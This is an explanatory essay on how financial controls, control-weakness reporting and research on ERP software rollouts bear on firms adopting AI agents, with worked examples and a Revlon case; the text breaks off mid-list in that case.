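# What the record of ERP rollouts suggests about control failures as firms adopt AI agents

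## How financial controls work and how their failure is reported

An enterprise resource planning (ERP) system is software that runs a firm's accounting, purchasing, stock, sales and payroll on one shared database. When a warehouse clerk records a delivery, that single entry raises the stock count, adds a debt to the supplier in the ledger and updates the order in purchasing, so nobody has to copy the figure between departments' programs. The firm then depends on one system, and a wrong setting, or an employee with more access than the job needs, can affect the published accounts with no separate departmental books to check them against.

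Since 2004, US securities law has required public companies, starting with the larger ones, to report on whether the checks behind their accounts work. Accounting researchers have used those reports to study what happens when a firm changes its software, and their findings may also apply to firms adopting AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. An agent working on supplier invoices might read each one, look up the order in the ERP system, write to the supplier about a discrepancy and schedule the payment.

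Core processes are the routines that a business and its accounts depend on, such as paying suppliers, billing customers and closing the books. A control is a step in one of these routines that is meant to prevent an error or fraud, or to catch one soon afterwards. A second signature on a large order is a preventive control, and a monthly comparison of the ledger with the bank statement is a detective control. The terms "preventive" and "detective" come from *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard that governs how outside auditors examine a company's controls. The PCAOB regulates the auditors of US public companies.

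The controls that bear on published accounts are together called internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, defines ICFR in Rule 13a-15, *Controls and procedures*, as a process that a company's top executives design or supervise to give reasonable assurance that the financial statements are reliable and follow US accounting rules. ICFR includes keeping accurate records, spending money only as management has authorized, and stopping or promptly noticing any misuse of assets large enough to matter.

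"Reasonable assurance" is weaker than a guarantee. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) names arithmetic mistakes, misapplied accounting rules and fraud as sources of misstatement. No set of controls stops all of them, because employees make errors, two employees can collude, and a senior manager can override a check.

### Paying a supplier in an ERP system

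Before a hypothetical manufacturer can order steel brackets, it needs a record in its system with the supplier's name and bank account. One employee enters the record, and another approves it after confirming the details directly with the supplier, because an easy way to steal from a company is to replace a real supplier's account number with one's own. Wolters Kluwer (2025), which sells compliance software, lists this dual approval as an example of a purchasing control.

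A buyer then enters an order for 1,000 brackets. The software fills in the price, $12 each, from a price table that holds the suppliers' contract prices. The $12,000 total exceeds this buyer's $10,000 approval limit, so the system holds the order until the purchasing manager approves it.

The truck delivers 980 brackets. A warehouse clerk counts them and records the number, and the ledger now shows $11,760 of new stock and the same amount owed. The supplier bills for the full $12,000 order. The system compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice before it schedules a payment. Accountants call this check the three-way match. The firm allows a difference of up to 1 percent so that rounding does not hold up every bill. This invoice is about 2 percent more than the value of the delivered brackets, so the system blocks it and sends it to the buyer, who obtains a $240 credit.

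The corrected invoice joins the week's payment list. The software compares it with earlier invoices by supplier, bank account, number, amount and date to check whether the supplier has billed twice. A treasury employee who is not allowed to enter invoices reviews the list and releases the money.

At least six people have handled this purchase because of segregation of duties, which means splitting a transaction among people so that no one person can both commit and hide an error or fraud. The match depends on this separation because the software only compares records with one another and cannot check what arrived at the loading dock. An employee who could create a supplier, place an order, record a delivery and enter an invoice could bill the company for brackets that never existed, and all three records would agree.

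A firm that keeps paper records divides duties by assigning jobs, while one with an ERP system does so by assigning access rights. Those rights stop matching people's jobs when they change posts and keep their old permissions. *Internal Control of Financial Reporting With ERP*, published by ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, describes a company that set up automated reports of segregation-of-duties violations for this reason. The company also wanted to detect purchase orders dated after the supplier's invoice, which can mean that someone made the purchase before creating the order.

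The match is automated, so its reliability depends on IT general controls, which govern who can use a system, how it is changed and how it is run. When these controls fail, the match can run exactly as configured and still be unreliable. A payables clerk with administrator rights could give herself the treasury role on Friday, release a payment and remove the role on Monday. A programmer under pressure to clear a backlog of blocked invoices could raise the match tolerance from 1 percent to 100 percent. If nobody reviewed the change, the system would then pay up to twice the value of what arrived. Or the overnight job that loads delivery records from a distant warehouse could fail unnoticed, leaving the match to run on incomplete data.

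Fully automated controls do not generally break down through human failure, so the PCAOB allows an auditor who has tested one to rely on it in later years without repeating the test. This applies only if the control has not changed and the general controls over program changes, access and operations remain effective. A single failure in the general controls can therefore undermine every automated control on the system. When a company installs a new ERP system, the auditor can no longer rely on earlier tests, because they were of different software.

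### From a deficiency to a restatement

Companies and auditors grade a control failure by comparing the size of the error it could let through with the threshold for a material error. An error is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The SEC staff's 2007 FAQ, *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, refers companies to the Supreme Court cases behind that test. For the bracket buyer, we can assume a threshold of $5 million.

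In this example, the price table now contains a fault. Company procedure requires a second employee to check every change to the table against the signed contract, but this year nobody did. Under the PCAOB's definition, this is a deficiency, which exists when the design or operation of a control does not let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time during their normal work. The failure here is in operation, because the procedure existed and nobody followed it. If the firm had no procedure for reviewing price changes, the failure would be in design.

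The three-way match can miss a wrong price in the table, because the order takes its price from the table and suppliers often bill the price printed on the order. How serious this gap is depends on how much the firm spends at the table's prices and what other checks it has. In the raw-materials cases below, the firm buys $200 million of materials a year, and its controller (the head of accounting) compares spending with budget each month and investigates any difference above a set threshold.

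| Invented case | Largest yearly overcharge the controls could miss | Actual error | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The table covers only office supplies, $400,000 a year | $400,000 | None | Deficiency |
| Raw materials; controller investigates monthly gaps above $250,000 | $3 million | None | Significant deficiency |
| Raw materials; controller investigates monthly gaps above $1 million | $12 million | None | Material weakness |
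| As above, and the firm finds wrong prices after publishing its annual report | $12 million | $8 million | Material weakness and restatement |

The error from the office-supplies failure is limited, since a cost generally cannot be overstated by more than the amount in the books. For raw materials, the grade depends on the controller's threshold. Errors that stay just under $250,000 a month total no more than $3 million a year, so the budget check is a compensating control, precise enough to catch a material error that the missing review would have let pass. At a threshold of $1 million a month, up to $12 million a year could go undetected, and the check is too imprecise to compensate for the missing review.

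A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting. Classifying a gap that could allow a $3 million error takes judgment, and another auditor might call it an ordinary deficiency. If a gap in the stock count could allow another $3 million error, the two gaps together could amount to a material weakness in the inventory account.

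A material weakness is a control deficiency, or several together, that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement going uncaught in the annual or interim statements. The SEC adopted a definition for its own rules in 2007. The PCAOB takes the meaning of "reasonable possibility" from an accounting standard on contingencies, which sets a low threshold of anything more than remote. The auditor does not have to express the likelihood as a percentage.

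In the third case, every price in the table was right, but the grade would stand even if the auditor checked them all against the contracts. The PCAOB bases severity on what the controls could fail to catch, whether or not a misstatement has occurred. It also does not allow an auditor to conclude from an absence of errors that a control works, since the prices may have been correct all year only because careful people typed them in.

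In the last case somebody did enter wrong prices, which raised the cost of materials by 4 percent. The error came to $8 million over the year but only about $667,000 a month, so the controller never investigated. An internal auditor found it in June, months after the annual report became public, so the company had to issue a restatement, which is a correction of financial statements it has already published. If she had found the error before publication, the company would have fixed the books and published correct annual figures, though it might still have had to correct earlier quarterly reports.

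The PCAOB lists a restatement for a material error as an indicator of material weakness. A material weakness is a much less reliable sign of a restatement, since many weaknesses never produce an error. A restatement can also expose a weakness that the company did not report at the time. In this example, the firm might well have told investors in its annual report that its controls were effective.

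### What companies must report, and who checks

The reporting duties come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify personally, in each annual and quarterly report, that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material untruth, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. They must also disclose any material weaknesses and significant deficiencies to the auditors and the board's audit committee. The law does not require them to publish significant deficiencies, so investors see, and researchers can count, mostly material weaknesses.

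Section 404 applies once a year. Under 404(a), management must publish its assessment of whether ICFR was effective at the end of the fiscal year. Under 404(b), the outside auditor must also give an opinion, known as auditor attestation.

Many companies are exempt from the second duty. Congress exempted smaller filers in 2010 and "emerging growth companies", broadly firms that have recently gone public, in 2012. The SEC then exempted more small, low-revenue companies in *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (Federal Register, 2020). In May 2026 it proposed ending attestation for a category that would include about 80 percent of public companies, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026).

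Where attestation applies, the auditor follows AS 2201. An amended version, which revises one planning paragraph and adds one new paragraph, takes effect on December 15, 2026. The auditor starts with the financial statements, then identifies the accounts where a material error could arise and the controls over those accounts. For supplier payments, the auditor would typically follow one purchase from order to ledger, using the same documents and software as the staff. Asking employees whether a control works is never enough by itself. The other tests, from weakest to strongest evidence, are watching employees perform the control, inspecting the documents it produces, and performing it again independently.

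One material weakness is enough for an adverse opinion on ICFR. The company can still receive a clean opinion on its accounts for the same year, because the auditor can do extra work on the numbers. When a company outsources work such as payroll, management remains responsible for assessing the controls over that work, though it may rely on a suitable report from the provider's auditors.

The annual assessment describes controls on a single date, so anyone using it to study system changes may miss problems that a firm fixed within the year. If the bracket buyer's controls fail in March, and by December new ones have run long enough for the auditor to test them, the auditor can judge ICFR effective at year-end without testing the old controls for that opinion.

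Management cannot grade itself against a standard of its own invention. The SEC requires a recognized framework that a body has developed with public comment, and the usual choice is COSO's *Internal Control* (2013). COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a private body that five accounting and finance associations fund. It published the original framework in 1992, and in 2026 it added guidance on generative AI. The framework covers a company's operations and legal compliance as well as its reporting, and it divides internal control into five components:

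- Control environment: the integrity, competence and accountability of the organization, starting with its board. If the chief financial officer lets a favored executive skip the approval limit, the failure is here.
- Risk assessment: working out what could go wrong, including through fraud or change. A firm about to replace its ERP system should ask which controls will disappear with the old one.
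- Control activities: the match, the approval limit, the split of duties and the IT general controls.
- Information and communication: getting reliable data to the people who need it, such as an accurate delivery count to accounts payable.
- Monitoring activities: checking that the rest still works, for instance through internal audit, and reporting failures to someone who can fix them.

The components of COSO's internal control framework are divided into seventeen principles. Under principle 9, an organization should identify and assess changes that could significantly affect internal control. Under principle 11, it should develop general controls over technology, and under principle 12, it should set policies and the procedures that put them into practice. A firm that goes live on new software without updating its procedure manual has a problem under all three.

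### Reporting a new system

Rule 13a-15 also requires management to evaluate, every quarter, any change that has materially affected ICFR or is reasonably likely to. Item 308(c) of Regulation S-K, reproduced by FindLaw, requires the company to disclose such changes to investors. The SEC has proposed letting companies report every six months. This was still a proposal in late November, when Wharton faculty criticized it in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026).

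SEC staff, in their answers to companies' questions, give the implementation of a new information system as an example of a change to disclose if it materially affected ICFR. Such a change need not respond to a weakness or make controls worse, so a company installing an ERP system may mention it in a quarterly report while its controls are working properly.

The filings are therefore a useful but incomplete record of system changes. Each company judges whether a change is material, and the staff's answers are not binding rules. A firm that replaces its purchasing software and considers the effect on ICFR minor can leave the change out, and a researcher reading its filings could not distinguish it from a firm that changed nothing.

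## Whether firms with ERP systems report more control failures

Firms that run an ERP system tend to report fewer control weaknesses than similar firms without one. The most direct evidence comes from *The Impact of Enterprise Resource Planning (ERP) Systems on the Effectiveness of Internal Controls*, which Morris published in 2011. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, software vendors promoted ERP systems as a route to compliance because they have built-in checks such as approval limits and the three-way match. Morris tested this claim by comparing the Section 404 reports of firms that implemented ERP systems between 1994 and 2003 with those of matched firms that had not. The ERP firms were less likely to report weaknesses, whether entity-wide, such as an accounting department with too few qualified people, or in a single account, such as inventory.

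Morris's study covers settled use of ERP systems, the period after staff have learned the system and the firm has found and fixed its early faults. It does not cover the changeover, the months around go-live when a firm starts running on the new software. Section 404 first applied to larger filers, for fiscal years ending after November 15, 2004, as Ge and McVay (2005) note in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*. By the time anyone published a Section 404 report on them, the last firms in Morris's sample had used their systems for about a year, and the first for about ten. A company that went live in 1998 and paid suppliers twice that autumn would enter Morris's data as it was in 2004 or later, by which time the problem was probably long gone.

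Sambhara (2015), in *Risks, Controls and Business Value of IT-Enabled Interfirm and Intrafirm Processes*, a dissertation at Georgia State University, found a weaker benefit and an important exception to it. Sambhara measured each firm's use of accounting enterprise systems as the share of its sites with at least 50 employees that ran one, and counted the material weaknesses the firm reported a year later. The sample consists of 278 firms that each reported at least one material weakness between 2003 and 2009. Most firms in the wider data never reported any, so the analysis cannot show whether the software helped those firms avoid material weaknesses. It can show whether a firm in the sample reported fewer weaknesses over time as more of its sites adopted the software.

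Sambhara found that firms using ERP systems more widely had slightly fewer weaknesses in managerial processes, which include written accounting policies, account reconciliations and large year-end corrections. The result is only just significant at the 10 percent level in a one-tailed test, which is a lenient standard. Sambhara found no reliable effect on operational processes, which include segregation of duties, journal entries and IT security. This is surprising because one would expect built-in controls to help most with these processes. However, fewer firms had operational weaknesses, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

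The exception was firms that also reported a weakness in the competence of their accounting staff or leadership, where wider use of the software went with more weaknesses. Sambhara's model predicts 5.2 managerial weaknesses for such a firm at low use and 6.5 at high use, while the prediction for a firm with competent staff falls from 0.31 to 0.25. Sambhara concludes that the technology complements skilled accountants and cannot replace them. Some of the pattern may arise because firms in serious accounting trouble buy software to get out of it, but the finding still suggests that some firms could have done worse even in a study like Morris's, which found a benefit on average.

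### Earnings figures after an ERP system goes in

A company can distort its profit figures without reporting a control weakness, so several researchers have examined the earnings figures themselves. Most use a measure called discretionary accruals.

If a manufacturer ships $1 million of goods in December and the customer pays in February, the manufacturer records the sale as December revenue, before any cash arrives. It also sets aside an allowance for customers who will never pay. Entries like these, which separate profit from cash, are called accruals. Many are mechanical, but some depend on judgment. A bad-debt allowance of 4 percent gives a lower profit this year than one of 2 percent, and both may be defensible.

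Researchers cannot see the judgment, so they estimate it. They typically predict a firm's accruals from its sales growth and equipment, using other firms in the same industry, and treat the difference between actual and predicted accruals as discretionary. If a firm reports a profit of $50 million and operating cash flow of $38 million, its accruals are $12 million. If comparable firms would have had $9 million, the remaining $3 million is discretionary. Large discretionary accruals in either direction are a common proxy for earnings management, which means choosing accounting treatments or timing business decisions to make profit look a certain way. They can also result from unusual but legitimate accruals or from prediction error.

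Brazel and Dang (2008), in *The Effect of ERP System Implementations on the Management of Earnings*, found that the absolute size of discretionary accruals rose after firms implemented ERP systems, and rose more at firms that had installed more of the software's modules. They also found that reporting lag, the time a firm takes to announce its earnings after the period ends, shortened among firms with an incentive to announce sooner. The systems therefore seem to have sped up reporting while leaving more room for managers' choices in the accounts.

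At least part of the increase may have a more innocent explanation. A firm about to switch systems may build up stock in case the switch goes badly, or find while cleaning its data that the old inventory records were wrong and write off the difference. Either would produce unusual accruals without anyone trying to manage earnings. An absolute measure is especially likely to pick these up as earnings management, because it counts an odd write-off and a deliberate boost to profit in the same way.

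Morris and Laksmana (2010) used a comparison group to help separate the effect of the software from other changes affecting firms at the time. They studied 143 firms, in 32 industry groups, that implemented ERP systems between 1994 and 2003. *The impact of ERP utilization and ESG practices on earnings management* (Hsiung and Chen, 2024) summarizes the study and reports that short-term discretionary accruals drove the result, while long-term ones did not change significantly in either group. Short-term accruals include stock, customers' unpaid bills and debts to suppliers, which an ERP system records every day, so it makes sense that any effect would appear there. The summary does not give the direction of the effect, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Brazel and Dang.

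*Change in earnings quality surrounding ERP implementation* (Dehning, Sinha and Sinha, 2017) reported a more favorable result on a different measure. The estimated probability that a firm had violated generally accepted accounting principles, the US accounting rules, fell significantly after implementation. The drop was smaller for larger firms and greater for fast-growing ones. The paper's keywords include the Beneish M-Score, a formula that estimates how likely it is that a firm manipulated its earnings by combining ratios from its accounts, such as growth in unpaid customer bills relative to sales. A lower score means that the accounts look less like those of known manipulators, but it doesn't establish that there were fewer violations.

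Before giving their results, Dehning and colleagues set out several arguments about how an ERP system should affect earnings management. Managers determined to manage earnings may find a way around the system. Auditors may find manipulation easier to detect, which would deter it. Or managers may see a bad quarter coming early enough to change the firm's operations, and so have less need to adjust the accounts.

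The last of these possibilities is not entirely reassuring, because changing operations to meet a profit target is itself a form of earnings management. Researchers call it "real" earnings management to distinguish it from the accounting kind, known as accrual management. A manager might postpone maintenance, cut the advertising budget or offer steep discounts in December to pull sales forward from January. Paredes and Wheatley (2018), in *Do Enterprise Resource Planning Systems (ERPs) Constrain Real Earnings Management?*, found that such behavior declined after firms implemented ERP systems, and took this as a sign that the systems constrain opportunistic managers. Hsiung and Chen found the opposite among listed firms in Taiwan from 2003 to 2021. Firms that had used an ERP system longer showed less accrual management but more real earnings management.

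The two studies differ in country and method. Hsiung and Chen used years of ERP use, while most others compare firms before and after adoption, or with and without the system. One possible explanation for their result is that managers who want to report better earnings cut spending instead of adjusting the accounts, because the software records every adjustment. If so, a study that measured only accruals would overstate how much the system reduced earnings management, since some of it would have shifted to spending cuts.

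Dorantes, Li and colleagues (2013) reasoned in *The Effect of Enterprise Systems Implementation on the Firm Information Environment* that managers should forecast earnings better if these systems give them better internal information, and found that they did. Their sample consists of 353 announcements from 1995 to 2008 that a system had gone live, according to the appendices to *How ERP Systems Affect Firm Risk* (Tian and Xu, 2015). Better forecasts suggest that the internal numbers arrive sooner and are more useful. But a manager can also hit a forecast by adjusting accruals until profit matches it, and if Brazel and Dang are right, that may have become more common in the same period.

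### Violations at individual plants

All of these studies compare whole firms, and firms that buy ERP systems differ from others in many ways. *Does Information Technology Reduce Corporate Misconduct?* (Heese and Pacelli, 2023) tries to avoid this problem by comparing sites within firms. Large companies usually install an ERP system site by site over several years, so some of a firm's sites have it before others. The paper follows 5,733 factories, warehouses, stores and other facilities, belonging to 722 public companies, from 2005 to 2017. Its adoption dates come from Aberdeen, a marketing-data company that surveys IT staff at individual sites. Its data on violations, about 12,000 of them with almost $23 billion in penalties, come from Violation Tracker, a database of federal penalties that the nonprofit Good Jobs First maintains.

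Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change at plants that installed ERP with the change at plants that hadn't yet. For example, a company might install ERP at its Ohio plant in 2010 and leave its Texas plant on the old software until 2013. Ohio's yearly penalties then fall from $100,000 to $60,000, while Texas's fall from $80,000 to $65,000. Texas's $15,000 drop happened without ERP, perhaps because the company hired a better safety director, so the method subtracts it from Ohio's $40,000 drop and estimates that ERP reduced yearly penalties by $25,000.

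The calculation assumes that without the software Ohio would have followed the same path as Texas. Nobody can observe that, but Heese and Pacelli plotted the years before adoption and found no sign that the adopting facilities were already diverging from the others. In their strictest version, they also compared facilities of the same firm in the same year, which removes the effect of firm-wide changes such as a new chief executive.

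The paper estimates that after adoption, a facility's violations fell by about 1.1 percent and its penalties by about 17 percent. It interprets the gap as a sign that ERP systems help firms avoid the more severe violations, but much of the gap seems to come from how the two figures were calculated.

Most facilities have no violations in a typical year, and zero has no logarithm, so Heese and Pacelli added one to every count and dollar amount before taking logarithms. On that scale, going from no violations to one adds about 0.7, while going from no penalty to $22,000, roughly the average workplace-safety penalty in their data, adds about 10. They also estimated that adoption lowers the chance of any violation in a given year by 1.6 percentage points. Multiplying 1.6 points by each of those increases gives about 1.1 percent for violations and 16 percent for penalties, very close to the two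 headline figures. A small drop in the chance of being fined at all would therefore produce both figures, even if the remaining violations were as severe as before.

Heese and Pacelli ran several other versions, including a Poisson model, which uses counts and dollar amounts directly, without adding one to them. The Poisson percentages below are converted from their coefficients.

| Version of the estimate | Change in penalties | Change in violations |
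|---|---|---|
| Main sample | −17% | −1.1% |
| Adding 51,307 facilities with no violations | −3% | −0.3% |
| Only facilities with a violation in the previous three years | almost −40% | almost −3% |
| Poisson model | −11% | −19% |

The direction is the same in every row and is a more useful finding than the size, which is very uncertain. In the Poisson model, violations fall by more than penalties. The main sample includes only facilities that regulators penalized at least once, so its percentages do not describe an ordinary site. The facilities in the second row are on average about 75 times smaller by sales, and many of them probably had little for a federal inspector to look at.

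Heese and Pacelli propose two channels for the effect, one of which is closer monitoring. An ERP system gathers information from across the plant into standard reports, so a manager can see, for instance, that a press is overdue for maintenance before it injures someone. To test this, they compared facilities that had installed analytics software along with the ERP system to those that had installed the ERP system alone. Penalties fell by about 15 percent at facilities with analytics and by a statistically negligible 1 percent at those without. The data seems to have mattered little unless the facility also had tools to analyze it. But plants that pay for analytics may also have more attentive managers, who would have found the overdue press anyway.

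The other channel is less employee discretion. An ERP system can block the release of a hazardous chemical to a worker with no record of the required training, just as it can block payment of an invoice that fails the match. Heese and Pacelli expected this to work only where employees use the system as intended. They had no direct measure of resistance to technology, so they classed counties with older populations and fewer science and engineering jobs as resistant. The effect disappeared in those counties. A county's age profile is a crude guide to what happens on one shop floor, but the result fits the familiar problem of people under pressure working around built-in controls.

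The weakest part of the paper is its attempt to rule out hidden causes with instrumental variables. An instrument should make a facility more likely to adopt ERP but have no other connection with its violations. Heese and Pacelli used the average IT budget in the facility's industry and, separately, whether its county had hosted a node of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Both instruments link ERP to fewer violations, but the estimated reduction in penalties is more than 99 percent with the first and about 77 percent with the second, compared with 17 percent in the main estimate. Effects that large suggest that the instruments capture something besides ERP. For instance, counties that hosted an ARPANET node may have different kinds of employers.

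The abstract of the 2023 working paper states that ERP adoption reduces violations and penalties. *Enterprise Resource Planning (ERP) System Implementations and Corporate Misconduct* (Heese and Pacelli 2025), the version published in *The Accounting Review*, is more cautious. Its abstract describes adoptions as "associated with substantial reductions" and gives no percentages, so anyone who quotes the 1.1 and 17 percent figures should cite the working paper. The 2025 abstract also reports larger effects at facilities with advanced analytics and among workforces less resistant to new technology, in line with the working paper's tests.

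The study is also weaker evidence about financial controls than its size might suggest. Workplace safety accounts for 46 percent of the violations and environmental rules for another 21 percent, while only 35 of the roughly 12,000 concern securities law. The study supports the general idea that ERP systems can make people follow rules, but it does not show whether the accounts become more reliable as a result.

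### Why the findings conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. At the manufacturer that buys steel brackets, an ERP system might block every mismatched invoice and keep the clerks' duties separate, so that the auditor finds no material weakness. The chief financial officer can still decide in January that 2 percent of customers will fail to pay, when last year's figure was 4 percent. Morris's comparison would count the firm as having no material weakness, while the lower estimate would add to its discretionary accruals in Brazel and Dang's. Automated controls mostly govern routine transactions, and earnings management mostly happens in the estimates made after those transactions are recorded.

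Heese and Pacelli, reviewing the earlier work, offer another explanation for Brazel and Dang's result: firms that implement ERP systems tend to cut back their traditional controls. This seems plausible. If the software compares every invoice with its order, a firm may see little reason to keep a supervisor who reads through the invoices and asks about strange ones, though the supervisor may have been catching problems that the software wasn't designed to catch.

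A report of no weaknesses also depends on what the auditor can see. An ERP system records who approved what and when, so a firm can show that a control operated where previously a signature might have been missing. Some of the ERP firms' advantage in Morris's study could come from better proof that the controls ran, with no change in how many errors got through. That proof would still be a real gain for the firm, but investors would be partly mistaken to assume that a cleaner report meant more accurate accounts.

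Selection is a harder problem, because firms choose whether to adopt ERP systems. Heese and Pacelli found that larger and more profitable firms were more likely to have them, and according to Sambhara's review of earlier research, loss-making firms are more likely to have material weaknesses. A profitable company with a well-staffed accounting department might buy an ERP system and also report clean controls without one causing the other. Matching firms, as Morris did, can make two groups alike in what a researcher can measure, but not in unmeasured traits such as how careful the finance chief is.

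The bias could also run the other way if firms with bad controls buy ERP software to fix them, which would make the software look worse than it is. Sambhara writes that the need to strengthen internal controls and comply with Sarbanes-Oxley drove much of the large-scale spending on accounting systems. *Configuring the Enterprise Systems Portfolio*, a study of 697 public firms, likewise starts from the idea that the risk of poor financial information shapes which enterprise systems a firm chooses. Morris's firms had implemented by 2003, before the first Section 404 reports, so this bias probably affects his study less than studies of later adopters. Heese and Pacelli's comparison within firms is the best protection against both kinds of bias, and they found no evidence that a facility's past violations affected whether it had an ERP system.

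Firms that disappeared are another gap in the evidence. Morris (2012), in *Survivor Bias In Firm Specific Longitudinal Studies*, traced 91 firms with announced ERP projects that Hayes, Hunton and Reck had used in a 2001 study of stock prices. By the end of 2009, only 50 still had share-price data of their own. Of the rest, 21 had merged or been acquired, 12 had left the major exchanges or gone private, 6 had filed for bankruptcy and 2 could not be traced. Morris and Laksmana's study of earnings management and Morris's study of control weaknesses both drew on this list of 91 firms, so they are not fully independent evidence.

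Morris tested whether including the missing firms would have changed the finding on stock returns. The surviving firms had beaten the market by an average of 0.56 percentage points a month. With reasonable substitute values for the missing data, the average for 89 of the 91 firms was 0.37 points, still clearly above zero. He concluded that researchers should find out why firms disappeared before assuming that leaving them out makes the results look better than they are, and he noted that some had been successful enough for other companies to buy them.

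That check does not cover controls. A firm that went bankrupt in 2002 never filed a Section 404 report, and a firm close to bankruptcy may well have had weak controls. But the firms without ERP systems in Morris's comparison also had to survive until 2004, so weak firms dropped out of both groups. This would favor ERP only if failed software projects helped push firms out of the sample, or if ERP firms dropped out for some other reason connected with their controls. These studies did not measure either possibility.

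Dorantes and colleagues drew their sample from go-live announcements, so it can miss companies that abandoned a system before it went live. Morris's comparison has a different problem. Firms do not have to announce their software, so some of the firms he classed as having no ERP system may have had one. If so, his comparison would understate the true difference between the two groups.

Whether a firm is still changing over to ERP or has settled into using it may explain more of the conflict than any of these. Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002) found that firms investing in ERP tended to do better on many financial measures, but that their performance and productivity slowed shortly after implementation. Jones and Kalmi's *Firm and Employee Effects of an Enterprise Information System* describes a retail chain where sales and inventory turnover dropped by 7 percent at first and took six to twelve months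 to recover. Employees' work also became more intense in the early period. These measures don't cover controls, but a clerk who is struggling to record deliveries on an unfamiliar screen is likely to be worse at checking them as well.

Heese and Pacelli found that violations dropped immediately after ERP adoption and that the drop lasted about five years. This is some evidence that a changeover does not always make compliance worse, at least for safety and environmental rules, but their adoption dates are not precise enough to settle the question. Facilities did not answer the survey every year. Where a site skipped some years between reporting no ERP system and reporting one, they filled the gap using the date when its parent company first introduced ERP. That could put a plant's go-live a year or more too early, and a few bad months would not show up in the average. Using only the raw survey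 answers gave similar estimates, though with about half as many observations.

These studies offer almost no evidence about financial controls during the changeover to ERP. Most of the firms in Morris's study would have switched before Section 404 required any report on controls. Even after 2004, a firm that had control problems at go-live could still report effective controls if it fixed them by year-end. Detecting those problems requires studying firms that switched after reporting began and knowing when each one switched.

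## What goes wrong during the changeover, and how much haste matters

During a changeover, a firm replaces the software that runs its controls while changing the jobs of the people who operate them. Archival studies cover this period poorly, so most of the evidence comes from audit firms, advisers and companies that ran into trouble. These sources broadly agree on how controls break, but they offer much less evidence on why some firms have more trouble than others, or on whether rushing is the cause, as is commonly believed.

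### How controls fail at go-live

Suppose the manufacturer that buys steel brackets closes its old system on a Friday night and opens a new one on Monday morning. Over the weekend, the project team copies the supplier records, price table, open orders and unpaid invoices into the new system.

The team drew up its list of unpaid invoices on Thursday. On Friday afternoon, treasury released one last batch of payments from the old system, including $11,760 for the brackets. The new system, loaded from Thursday's list, still shows the firm owing that money. The three-way match doesn't catch the error, because the order, delivery record and invoice all agree. The check for duplicate bills doesn't catch it either, because the new system holds one copy of the invoice and no record of Friday's payment, so the firm pays twice. Someone could have prevented this by comparing total unpaid invoices in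 the two systems at the switch and explaining any difference.

Access rights are the next problem. The team has designed a role for each job, and some of the roles are wrong. On Monday, a payables clerk finds that she cannot correct a supplier's address. Suppliers are waiting, so an administrator gives her a broader role. She can now both create a supplier and enter its invoices, which segregation of duties is meant to prevent. The administrator means to narrow the role later but has several hundred other tasks on the list. Employees report missing access within minutes but have no reason to report excess access.

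Meanwhile, the firm has dropped a manual check in which a supervisor compared every large invoice with the delivery note. The project plan cut that task because the new match would do it. During testing, the team set the match to warn about differences instead of blocking payment, so that practice invoices would go through, and nobody changed it back. Until someone notices, neither check will stop the firm from paying a large invoice that doesn't match its delivery note.

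Staff also work around the new system. For example, when the receiving screen is slow and a truck is waiting, a warehouse clerk may type the delivery into a spreadsheet, planning to enter it in the system later. The spreadsheet has no approval limits and no log of who changed a figure. If the quarter ends before the clerk enters the delivery, the quarterly accounts leave out both the stock and the debt to the supplier.

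An untrained employee can do more damage by filling in the screen than by avoiding it. Suppose the delivery screen opens with the ordered quantity already entered, and a clerk who never learned to overwrite it accepts 1,000 brackets when 980 arrived. The purchase order, receipt and invoice all show 1,000, so the firm pays for 20 brackets it never received.

Grant Thornton's *Where does a new ERP system leave your risk and control environment?*, an advisory firm's guide for clients, names several of these problems. A "retired" control is a manual check that a firm removes without replacing. A "shadow" control is a workaround outside the ERP system, like the warehouse spreadsheet. An "orphaned" control still exists but has no clear owner, perhaps because the reorganization cut the job of the person who ran it. An "invisible" control is an automated check that runs in the background but that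 nobody has documented or properly tested. "Redundant" controls are old checks that staff keep performing out of habit, which takes up time in the weeks when they have least to spare. Grant Thornton doesn't count how often each type occurs, so the list is more useful as a checklist than as evidence.

Most of these faults, such as a $240 overpayment, are small on their own. They matter more during a changeover because the checks that would normally catch them weaken at the same time. One such check is the controller's monthly budget comparison, which in the earlier grading example was all that kept a significant deficiency from being a material weakness. After go-live, the new system may group costs under different account codes, so the figures no longer match the budget and the controller can attribute any gap to the new codes. The deficiency could therefore become a material weakness without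 any new fault in purchasing.

Grant Thornton notes that firms sometimes learn of some of these gaps only when auditors trace a transaction through the new system. By then the project team may have broken up, and the people who chose the settings may have left.

### Three troubled rollouts

A bad go-live can stop a firm from shipping goods or keeping reliable accounts, and either can happen without the other. For example, a company that ships three weeks late may still record every sale on the right date.

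The cosmetics company Revlon had both problems. In February 2018 it launched new SAP software in the US, and its factory in Oxford, North Carolina, then struggled to make some products and fill retailers' orders. The disruption cost about $64 million in net sales, according to the company's earnings release for the year, *Operating Income Growth Continued in the Fourth Quarter* (2019). That is about 2.5 percent of the year's sales and equal to roughly half the total decline from 2017.

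Revlon stated in its annual report that by December 31, 2018, the Oxford factory was running at the level it had reached before the new system, but management concluded that internal control over financial reporting was not effective on that date. Management identified the material weakness only after the year had ended, during its annual assessment, more than ten months after go-live. Investors therefore could not have learned of it from the quarterly reports Revlon published during 2018.

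Revlon described three linked deficiencies. It had not done an effective assessment of the risks that the new system posed to its controls. It had too few trained people who understood the controls and answered for them. As a result, controls failed in several places:

- recording inventory, customers' unpaid bills, sales and the cost of goods sold
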